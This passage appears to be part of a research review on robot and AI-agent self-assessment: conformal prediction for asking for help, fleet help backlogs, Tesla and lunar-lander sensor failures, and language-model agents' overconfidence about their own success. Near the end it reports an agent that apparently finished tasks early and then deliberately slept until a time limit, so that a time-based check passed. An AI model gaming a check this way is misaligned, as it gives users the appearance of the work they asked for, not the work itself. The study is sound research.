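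If the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and the cut-off is 0.2, the robot asks, because both bowls score above the cut-off. The user sets a target success rate instead of a penalty for asking for help, and the robot asks as often as it must to meet the target. For jobs with several steps, the researchers set the cut-off from the lowest score a correct choice received at any step, so the target applies to the whole job.

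| Test on a real robot | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Help requested | Task completed without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's preferences | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps | 38% |
| Tidying an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 51% |

KnowNo met its target for choosing the right plan in both tests, but in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee doesn't cover such failures. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the new scenarios resemble the 400 earlier ones.

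The robot still asked for help often. In the sorting test, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. With GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, it still met the target for kitchen plans but needed help in 86% of cases. With a guarantee of this kind, someone who looks only at the success rate can therefore miss that the planner is poor and relies more on human help.

Later systems moved beyond choosing between written plans. *INSIGHT* (2025) applied the idea to vision-language-action models, using a model's uncertainty about each piece of its output to decide when to call for help. It found conformal prediction useful as a baseline but concluded that policies acting over many steps need methods designed for them. The most reliable detectors were trained on detailed labels, which take more work to produce. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) gives a robot searching for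 a requested object two ways of deciding when to ask. The first keeps every candidate above a conformal cut-off and checks them until it finds the target. The second plans ahead and weighs what a question would reveal against the burden of asking it, which brings back a factor that KnowNo left out.

### Calling a larger model

The helper can also be another model. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation*, Sun, Li and Tian (2026) taught a system built on the robot policy π0.5 to call GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's much larger and slower general model, when it needs help.

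They defined π0.5's competence at a given point in a task as the share of attempts from that point that succeed. To measure it, they saved a simulated task partway through and let π0.5 continue from there several times. If it finished the task in two of ten attempts, its competence there was 20%. They then trained a small network to predict the need for help, which is 1 minus this share, from π0.5's internal features, its planned movements and the robot's state. The training data covered about 5,000 such states, some from attempts that were about to fail. This method avoids the drawback of whole-attempt labels noted in the previous section, but it requires returning to the same moment repeatedly, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

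In use, the network produces a score each time π0.5 plans. If four of the last five scores are above a threshold, or one is above a higher threshold, Astra takes control. It can move the arm itself or hand control back immediately.

The researchers ran 200 simulated attempts on LIBERO tasks with and without Astra.

| Measure | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 191 (95.5%) | 195 (97.5%) |
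| Successes on the 50 long tasks | 43 | 47 |
| Speed | 8.25 steps a second | 2.58 steps a second |
| Astra tokens per attempt | None | 15,881 |
| Steps that Astra controlled | None | 12.4% |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures, about 5,027 tokens per attempt and 5.5% of steps, but they exclude the long tasks, where all the improvement occurred.

All 139 attempts in which the network never called Astra succeeded, so it missed no failures. But many of its calls were unnecessary. It called Astra in 61 attempts, and in 48 of them Astra handed control straight back. When π0.5 continued alone from the first call in an attempt, it succeeded 78% of the time. On one set of tasks, which involved moving various objects, the network called for help in 19 of 50 attempts even though π0.5 would have succeeded 96% of the time.

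Astra moved the arm in 13 attempts, and 8 succeeded. From the same 13 starting points, π0.5 alone succeeded in 51% of continuations, equivalent to between 6 and 7 successes. So Astra's actions probably added only one or two successes, and some of the improvement from 191 to 195 may be due to chance. In four of the 13 cases, π0.5 failed every time it continued alone, but one of those attempts succeeded after Astra took over. In another case, π0.5 succeeded in all five continuations, but the attempt failed after Astra took over.

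A robot should therefore compare its own chance of success with the helper's. If a takeover lowers the payoff by 2 and the payoffs are otherwise as before, the robot should keep control unless the helper's chance is at least 3.3 percentage points higher than its own. Sun and colleagues trained their network to predict only how π0.5 would do. A second network that predicted Astra's chance of success from the same state might prevent some of the harmful takeovers.

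### Many agents asking at once

The decision rule so far assigns a fixed penalty to asking for help, but help can take longer to arrive when a whole fleet asks at once. In December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays in answering added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park.

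Waymo had set up these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its account doesn't include the number of requests or how long the cars waited, but a hypothetical fleet shows how such a backlog can develop. Suppose there are 500 cars and the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request about once an hour, which makes roughly eight a minute. In a power cut, each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, so 500 moving cars would send 100 requests a minute. The queue grows until only 200 cars are moving, because they send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. The other 300 are stopped, and each waits seven and a half minutes for an answer.

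Each car's request may be sensible on its own, but it also makes every other car wait longer. If the cars asked half as often, only 100 would be standing still and the wait would fall to two and a half minutes. Ordinary days are also a poor guide to how many staff the company needs. When cars are unsure for unrelated reasons, those that need a lot of help are balanced by those that need little, but a power cut affects all the cars at once.

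One response is to lower the threshold for acting as the queue grows. With a wait of seven and a half minutes at 1 point a minute, the threshold in the payoff example drops from 80% to 67.5%. This makes sense for a robot that might deliver a cold dinner. It achieves very little for cars at a junction, where a failure could be a serious crash. If a failure loses 5,000 points, the same wait lowers the threshold only from 99.8% to 99.6%, so the cars would ask for help almost as often.

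A better response is for staff who know that the power is out to tell the whole fleet, so that each car doesn't have to request help when it reaches a dark signal. Waymo's fix similarly gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross these junctions more decisively. However, wrong information would also reach every car. The fix also addresses only power cuts, so a flood or a failed map update could still produce another wave of requests.

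The power cut also shows that stopping isn't always a safe default, because a car waiting for an answer at a junction obstructs buses and ambulances. Basich and colleagues considered a more dangerous case, in which a self-driving car has to enter the oncoming lane to get round a parked vehicle. Before it pulls out, the car may ask for permission and wait. Once it is in the oncoming lane, their system no longer lets it ask and wait, because waiting there is unsafe. The car must instead either have a person already watching who can take over, or hand over control completely.

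The payoff example leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that waiting for help in the oncoming lane carries a 10% chance of a crash, with a loss of 50. Asking for help there has an expected payoff of 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−50) = −6.8, so the chance of success needed to justify carrying on falls from 80% to 72%. A car with a 75% chance of success should therefore ask for help before it pulls out, but keep going if it is already in the lane. The estimate is most useful just before the agent leaves its last safe place to stop, as the Ingenuity helicopter did at takeoff.

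### Whether people delegate better

In many systems, a person decides whether to rely on the agent. In an online experiment by Israelsen and colleagues, 255 people supervised simulated doughnut deliveries and could authorise or cancel the delivery for each map. They earned money for deliveries that arrived, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck and lost a little for cancelling, much as in the payoff example. Some saw the truck's outcome score in words, some saw its solver score, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. People who saw both completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. Israelsen and colleagues also report slightly higher trust in that group, and regard the small size of the increase as a good sign because the task was difficult and the truck often failed.

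Participants in the 155-person study mentioned in the first section had more control. They guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, and could drive it themselves, let it drive or abandon the task. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", based on 100 simulated runs. Each participant started a task with 5 points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for each move made by hand. Giving up therefore scored better on average than letting the robot drive when the robot's chance of success was below 40%.

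The drop in failures with accurate reports was significant but moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). People also gave up more often, probably because the reports showed them which tasks were hard. How well the robot drove was more strongly associated with the results (V = 0.35), so a self-estimate is no replacement for a better robot. People's ratings of the robot's reliability and capability rose slightly with accurate reports, but not significantly. By contrast, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) found that reports increased trust, improved performance and helped people make better choices about when to rely on the robot.

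These experiments give fairly consistent evidence that people delegate better when they get an accurate report before a short task. All three took place online, where a failure cost the participant a small bonus. Israelsen and colleagues mention similar results from a study with a physical robot. Still, a dispatcher who sees hundreds of reports a day may pay less attention to each one.

The 155-person study also included robots that chose their reports at random, to imitate a robot that can't judge itself. Participants didn't know which kind they had. According to *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, people tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate, taking the controls when the robot reported low confidence and letting it drive when it reported high confidence.

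## Why self-estimates fail under unfamiliar conditions

Suppose a sidewalk robot drives through an open gap between two walls on Monday. Overnight, a builder fits a pane of clean glass across the gap. On Tuesday the robot's sensors give exactly the same readings, but if it drives on, it crashes.

The robot calculates its self-estimate from its readings, which are the same on both days, so the estimate is the same too. An estimate of 100% is right on Monday and completely wrong on Tuesday, an estimate of 0% is the reverse, and an estimate of 50% is off by 50 percentage points on both days. Better software or more computing time can't help, because the data are identical. A longer memory helps only if some earlier observation differed, such as the sight of the builder's van.

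At best, the robot's estimate is right on average across gaps that look the same to it. If 99 in 100 such gaps are open, an estimate of 99% is calibrated, and with the payoffs from the previous section, driving on is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4. If the company then moves the robot to a district where only 60 in 100 are open, driving on is worth −14, but the readings are the same, so the robot still estimates 99%. That figure came from earlier deliveries or a designer's guess, and nothing in the readings shows that it is out of date.

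To do better, the robot needs more information. It could get this from a sensor that responds to glass, from creeping forward until a bumper touches something, or from reports of what happened to other robots. People sometimes walk into glass doors for the same reason, so the argument doesn't show that self-estimates are worthless. The accuracy of a self-estimate depends on how often situations that look alike to the agent turn out differently. Designers can measure this in the conditions they know, but they have to assume it for unfamiliar ones.

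### Formal limits and guarantees

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this result for classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input such as an image. Suppose an engineer knows how often each input occurs with each correct label in the old conditions, and how often each input occurs in the new ones, but has no correct labels from the new ones. For an arbitrary classifier, the engineer can work out the new accuracy only if their assumptions about the change leave a single possibility for the probability of each correct label given the input in the new conditions.

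The delivery robot can illustrate one of their examples. In the suburb, 20 of every 100 gaps contain glass. The camera picks up a reflection at 16 of these, and also at 16 of the 80 open gaps, because of puddles and low sun. The robot stops when there is a reflection and drives on when there isn't, so it hits the other four panes. Downtown, the camera reports reflections at 50 of every 100 gaps. There are at least two possible explanations:

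- Downtown has more glass, and the camera detects it as well as before. This is called label shift. Half the gaps must then contain glass, and the robot misses a fifth of them.
- Downtown has more gaps of the kind that produce reflections, but a gap with a given reading is as likely to contain glass as before. This is called covariate shift. Of the 50 gaps without a reflection, 4 in 68 contain glass, as in the suburb.

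| Per 100 gaps | Suburb | Downtown, label shift | Downtown, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections reported | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| Gaps the robot judges correctly | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Panes it drives into | 4 | 10 | 3 |

The robot's readings are consistent with the crash rate either more than doubling or falling. The robot can't determine from them whether label shift or covariate shift has occurred, and a method that is right under label shift will be wrong under covariate shift.

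Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical method that works well for some kinds of change. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. The predicted accuracy on new examples is the share of them above the same threshold. Across a range of image and text data, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But clean glass doesn't lower a classifier's confidence, so the method would predict high accuracy even in a street full of it.

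An agent might instead try to recognise that its data are unfamiliar. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study whether a program can learn to do this when the new data include kinds of things it was not trained on. They give a necessary condition for such learning and prove that it is impossible in some settings, though they note that some of the assumptions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. Recognising unfamiliar objects is easier for a factory camera that should only ever see three types of bolt than for a camera on a city street.

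*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results on learnability become positive under a weaker definition. The usual definition, called uniform, requires that one amount of training data be enough for every case under consideration. The weaker, non-uniform definition roughly means that some cases may need more data than others. It guarantees eventual success, but doesn't give engineers a fixed amount of data to collect before release.

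Abstaining allows stronger guarantees. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test examples, and declines to classify some of the batch. An adversary can choose any test examples, and the algorithm will still make few errors on those it classifies. It also rarely abstains on examples like the training data.

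*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) tightened the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss per test example is no more than

αm/n + (2d log₂ 2n + log₂ 1/δ)/n.

The number of test examples is n, the number an adversary has changed is m, and the penalty for abstaining is α, on a scale where the penalty for an error is 1. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the set of possible rules is, as the largest number of examples the rules can label in every possible way. The first term is the loss from abstaining on exactly the changed examples, so the second is the additional loss from failing to identify them exactly. With d = 10 and δ = 5%, the second term is about 0.03 for 10,000 examples but 0.22 for 1,000. A large neural network has a far higher d, which makes the bound useless at any realistic n.

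The guarantee also assumes that one fixed rule gives the correct label for every example, including the changed ones. It therefore doesn't cover the open gap and the clean pane, which produce identical inputs but have different correct labels. The algorithm also needs the test examples in a batch, whereas a robot has to decide about each gap when it gets there.

These results concern classifiers rather than whole agents, but an agent's estimate of its own success has the same problem. For example, conformal prediction guarantees a false-alarm rate only when new successful runs resemble the old ones.

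### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. Glare, fog and dust can impair the cameras it relies on, so Tesla added a system that is supposed to detect poor camera performance and warn the driver. NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether this system fails to do so, and has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed, FSD didn't detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both.

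Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

A failure rate can't be calculated from nine crashes, because nobody has published how often FSD has met glare, fog or dust and warned the driver in time. NHTSA also believes such crashes may have been under-reported for some periods, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for them.

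Unlike clean glass, fog and glare usually change the image. The cameras may well have recorded evidence of trouble that the software missed or detected too late. A car at 65 mph covers 29 metres a second, so a driver who has been relying on FSD can do little with an alert one second before impact. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A warning system that waits for signs of an obstacle would not help in such a case.

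NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. It now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. In July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long after the first sign of an obscured view it takes to recognise the problem, to issue an alert and to hand over control. The agency also demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone.

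Tesla had until 12 August to reply, according to an Electrek report relayed by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). The defect remains an allegation, and an engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

### A correct reading that software rejected

A self-check can also do harm by rejecting good data. In April 2023, a lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace was descending towards the Moon when it passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and its measured altitude jumped. According to ispace's account the following month, the reading was correct, but it differed so much from the lander's own estimate that the software classed it as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. The lander's estimated altitude reached zero when it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending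 slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

ispace had included the filter to protect the lander from a faulty sensor. A sudden jump in altitude could mean a broken sensor or a cliff, and the number alone can't settle which. The designers' assumption that a large jump meant a fault might have been reasonable over flat ground. But ispace had changed the landing site after completing a major design review in 2021, and its simulations didn't adequately cover the terrain on the new route. A map of the ground below or a second altimeter could have shown that the jump was real.

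### How well language-model agents predict their own success

A language-model agent can state its probability of success without checkers, simulations or a separate detector. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Models trained to predict which questions they could answer were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. Those tests involved single answers, whereas agents now carry out jobs with dozens of steps.

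Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models write fixes for 100 difficult software problems from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A fresh copy of the same model then read each fix and estimated the chance that it was correct. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before they began command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and an easier set, TBLite. They tested GLM-5.2, which is among the strongest models with publicly available weights, and two models small enough to run on a personal device.

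| Model | Task set | Time of estimate | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | After | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | After | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | After | 61% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Before | about 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Before | about 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Before | about 63% | 22% |

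The predicted figures in the last three rows come from adding the overconfidence that Suvarna and colleagues report to each model's success rate.

GLM-5.2 was the most successful of these models and the least overconfident, partly because a model that succeeds 62% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 38 points. The Brier score is a fairer test. On TBLite, where GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time, its estimates scored 0.21. Estimating 73% for every task would have scored 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.20, which is slightly better. All the other models in the table also did worse than a constant estimate equal to their own success rate. However, an agent can know this rate only if someone has scored its earlier attempts.

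Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked older models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All were overconfident, but most ranked the tasks by difficulty better than chance. More capable models were generally no better at ranking them, although Anthropic's Claude models showed an improving trend.

Agents' estimates of their own success often don't improve as they work through a task. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call on 499 software problems. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, while its actual success rate was 27%. The drop didn't help identify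 failing attempts, because it was slightly larger in successful ones. Barkan and colleagues took estimates from the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues took them from a separate copy that read the work so far.

All three models ranked attempts slightly more accurately from the problem alone than after reading the finished fix, though the differences were within the range of chance. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of a setting in the Chromium browser code. After reading a plausible but incorrect fix, it raised its estimate to 82%.

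Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions that need long web searches in *Last Step Matters*. The confidence that models stated at the last step separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. But halfway through, no measure they tried scored above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement partly to changes of direction. In one benchmark, 87% of attempts changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes. An agent that is 70% confident in its current line of search may abandon it two steps later, so that confidence has little bearing on the final answer. They found that waiting for the answer and starting again if confidence was low worked better than interrupting an attempt. These questions may differ from software fixes because a right answer has to match every clue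 and is therefore easy to recognise, whereas a fix can look right and still break something elsewhere.

Agents can also underestimate themselves. A competence standard often includes a time limit, and *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents could predict how long they would take. In a preliminary study, GPT-5.5 predicted an average of 72 minutes for programming jobs that took it 17.5, while Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes and took 85. Both models guessed about an hour and a half for most jobs regardless of length, and Opus's average was closer because it worked more slowly. On jobs that took Opus less than 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's. Forecasts by newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, were also mostly too high. A dispatcher that relied on such forecasts to enforce a one-hour limit would turn away many jobs that these agents could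 finish in time.

Giving the models more information before they started didn't reliably improve these forecasts. In another of the preliminary studies, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the program's documentation, then a sandbox to try it in. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts only got longer.

Asking agents to estimate their uncertainty may also affect how well they perform the task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of making agents track their uncertainty, using five models and five benchmarks. Average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method on every benchmark, with an expected calibration error between 24% and 66%.

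These experiments leave out some evidence a working agent would have. Kaddour and colleagues stopped the estimating models from running any code, and Suvarna and colleagues gave theirs only the task description. An agent that can run a program's tests should often make a better estimate, if the tests cover what the customer wants.

### Three causes and their remedies

A self-estimate can be wrong because the estimator shares the agent's blind spot, because it was calibrated under old conditions, or because it measures success at the wrong goal. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

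| Cause | Example | Remedy | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | The agent and its monitor use the same camera, which misses glass | A sensor or an outside check that fails for different reasons | Someone must decide which source to believe when they disagree |
| Old calibration | The robot's 99% comes from the suburb | Fresh trials with known results | Cases that look alike still get the same estimate |
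| Wrong goal | The estimate is for the next movement, but the customer wants the whole job done | Results scored by the customer's standard | Someone has to state that standard fully |

An engineer can get some idea of the cause from the errors. If estimates are too high by a similar amount everywhere but still rank the attempts well, the calibration is probably out of date. If failures and successes get the same scores, the estimator is probably missing whatever separates them. If the agent's own record shows success while customers complain, the engineer should check the agent's goal.

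#### Shared blind spots

An agent can't learn that its model is wrong from an estimate made with that same model. In the earlier example, 10,000 more simulations left the error unchanged. A second-level assessment that uses the original checkers has a similar limit. It helps to use a source of evidence whose failures have different causes.

If a camera and a second sensor each miss 10% of glass panes, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same pane only 1% of the time. But if the second sensor is also a camera, and 80% of each one's misses are panes too clean for any camera to detect, both miss at least 8% of panes. An ultrasonic sensor that missed 15% of panes for unrelated reasons would be a better addition, since it and the first camera would both miss only 1.5%.

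This is the reasoning behind adding radar to cameras, because sun glare doesn't affect radar. NHTSA has asked Tesla for each sensor's detection range in fog, smoke and glare, which is the right kind of evidence. But nobody has yet published an analysis showing that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. The ispace lander also shows that a second source isn't enough if the software discards it whenever the two disagree. With only two sources, a robot may have to treat disagreement as a reason to slow down or ask for help. A lander can't do either, so it needs a third source to break the tie.

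A second language model is a weaker safeguard than it appears. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, the three models, each from a different company, agreed on whether an attempt would succeed for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. The researchers also had GPT and Gemini models judge each other's fixes for 25 tasks. GPT rated its own fixes at 74% on average and Gemini's at 51%, and Gemini also rated GPT's fixes higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of fixes.

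Changing the instructions reduced overconfidence more. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for bugs before estimating, overconfidence fell to between 20 and 40 points, from between 34 and 55 in the ordinary review. In one example, a fix that added a missing field to a list failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%.

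For Gemini and Claude, the bug hunt lowered estimates more for failed fixes than for good ones, though the difference may be due to chance. For GPT, it lowered both by about the same amount, so GPT got no better at identifying the failed fixes.

A stronger model can judge a weaker model's work better than the weaker model can judge its own. Suvarna and colleagues gave several models 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task and had them choose the most promising. Choosing at random would succeed 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would succeed 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54% and GLM-5.2 reached 65%, so self-checking achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over random choice, and the outside check achieved about half. On one Terminal-Bench task where only one of the 32 attempts succeeded, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 successful, while GLM-5.2 picked the one that worked.

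The strongest model has no stronger one to consult, but it can still use other checks, such as running the program or asking a person who knows the job.

#### Calibration from old conditions

Collecting fresh results is the most direct way to find out how an agent does in new conditions, but Garg and colleagues describe it as prohibitively expensive and slow, particularly when conditions keep changing.

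A large drop in the robot's success rate takes few trials to notice. If the rate has fallen from 99% to 60%, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.6%, so ten supervised trials will almost certainly include a failure. A drop from 99% to 97% is much harder to detect, because even 100 trials have about a 5% chance of no failures. Someone can walk beside the robot and stop it before it hits the glass, which makes a trial safer but still takes a person's time.

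Recalibrating on fresh results can correct an agent's average estimate without improving how it ranks its attempts. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, which cut its ECE from 42% to 1%. Its AUROC was only 0.58, however, so most of the corrected estimates must lie fairly close to 35%. Under the payoffs in the previous section, which require an 80% chance of success, such an agent would hardly ever act. That would be right for these tasks but would give little help in deciding which fixes to accept. If the company then gave the agent easier work, the same correction would make it too pessimistic.

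Barkan and colleagues tested whether models could recalibrate themselves from experience by offering each one nine programming contracts in a row. The model earned $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure and could decline any contract. It could complete half the contracts, so it would earn nothing on average by accepting them all, and 50 cents per contract if it knew exactly which ones it could complete. The model could see all its earlier results.

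By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of them, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Most of the models that earned more accepted fewer contracts but became only slightly better at telling good ones from bad. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the losses came from overconfidence rather than poor decision-making.

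In the glass example, fresh trials would similarly show that only 60% of the gaps downtown are open. The robot would then stop and ask for help at every gap, including those it could have driven through. It would still need a sensor that detects glass to distinguish the open gaps from the blocked ones.

#### Success at the wrong goal

An estimate can be accurate but measure something other than what the customer wants. The OpenVLA score described in the first section reflects only the model's confidence in its next movement. Similarly, a confidence figure produced halfway through a web search may apply only to the current line of search. A better sensor wouldn't fix either problem, and neither would new trials if engineers scored them by the old goal.

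Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to predict the result of the whole task. The agent states its confidence at every step, and after the attempt ends, it receives a reward of 1 minus the Brier score of that estimate. Honest estimates earn the most on average. If the real chance of success is 30%, saying 30% earns an average of 0.79, while saying 90% earns 0.43.

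The main tests used a small language model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Training reduced the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) from 42% to below 12% without making it worse at the tasks. Hathidara compared the trained agent with an untrained one and with one that had learned only to state its confidence in the right format. A comparison with an agent trained to predict whether each step is correct would be needed to show how much of the gain comes from the choice of training goal.

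In tests on recorded attempts, training raised the agent's AUROC from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the environment. But failed attempts tend to be long, and a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained agent in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the effects of step number and output length, the trained agent's AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81. The agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and had more difficulty telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one.

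A badly stated goal can also hide a failure from the person checking. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work on a task for a set time, such as an hour. Judged only on time, GPT-6 Astra did very well, with 63% of its runs ending within 5% of the requested time. But in 14 of the 158 runs the researchers examined, it appeared to finish the task and then deliberately sleep until the time was nearly up. In those runs, a self-estimate that the agent met the time requirement would have been correct, though the user presumably wanted it to do more work.

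An agent can't detect a mismatch between its goal and what the user wants by examining the goal alone. One remedy is to show a person the goal before the agent acts on it. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes LIMP, a system that turns a request in everyday language into explicit constraints and a map of the relevant objects, which the user can inspect. If asked to bring a red book to the sofa without entering a certain area, the robot would show which book, sofa and area it had identified. The user could then correct a wrong book, but a condition that neither the user nor the robot had included, such as keeping the book dry, would still be missing.
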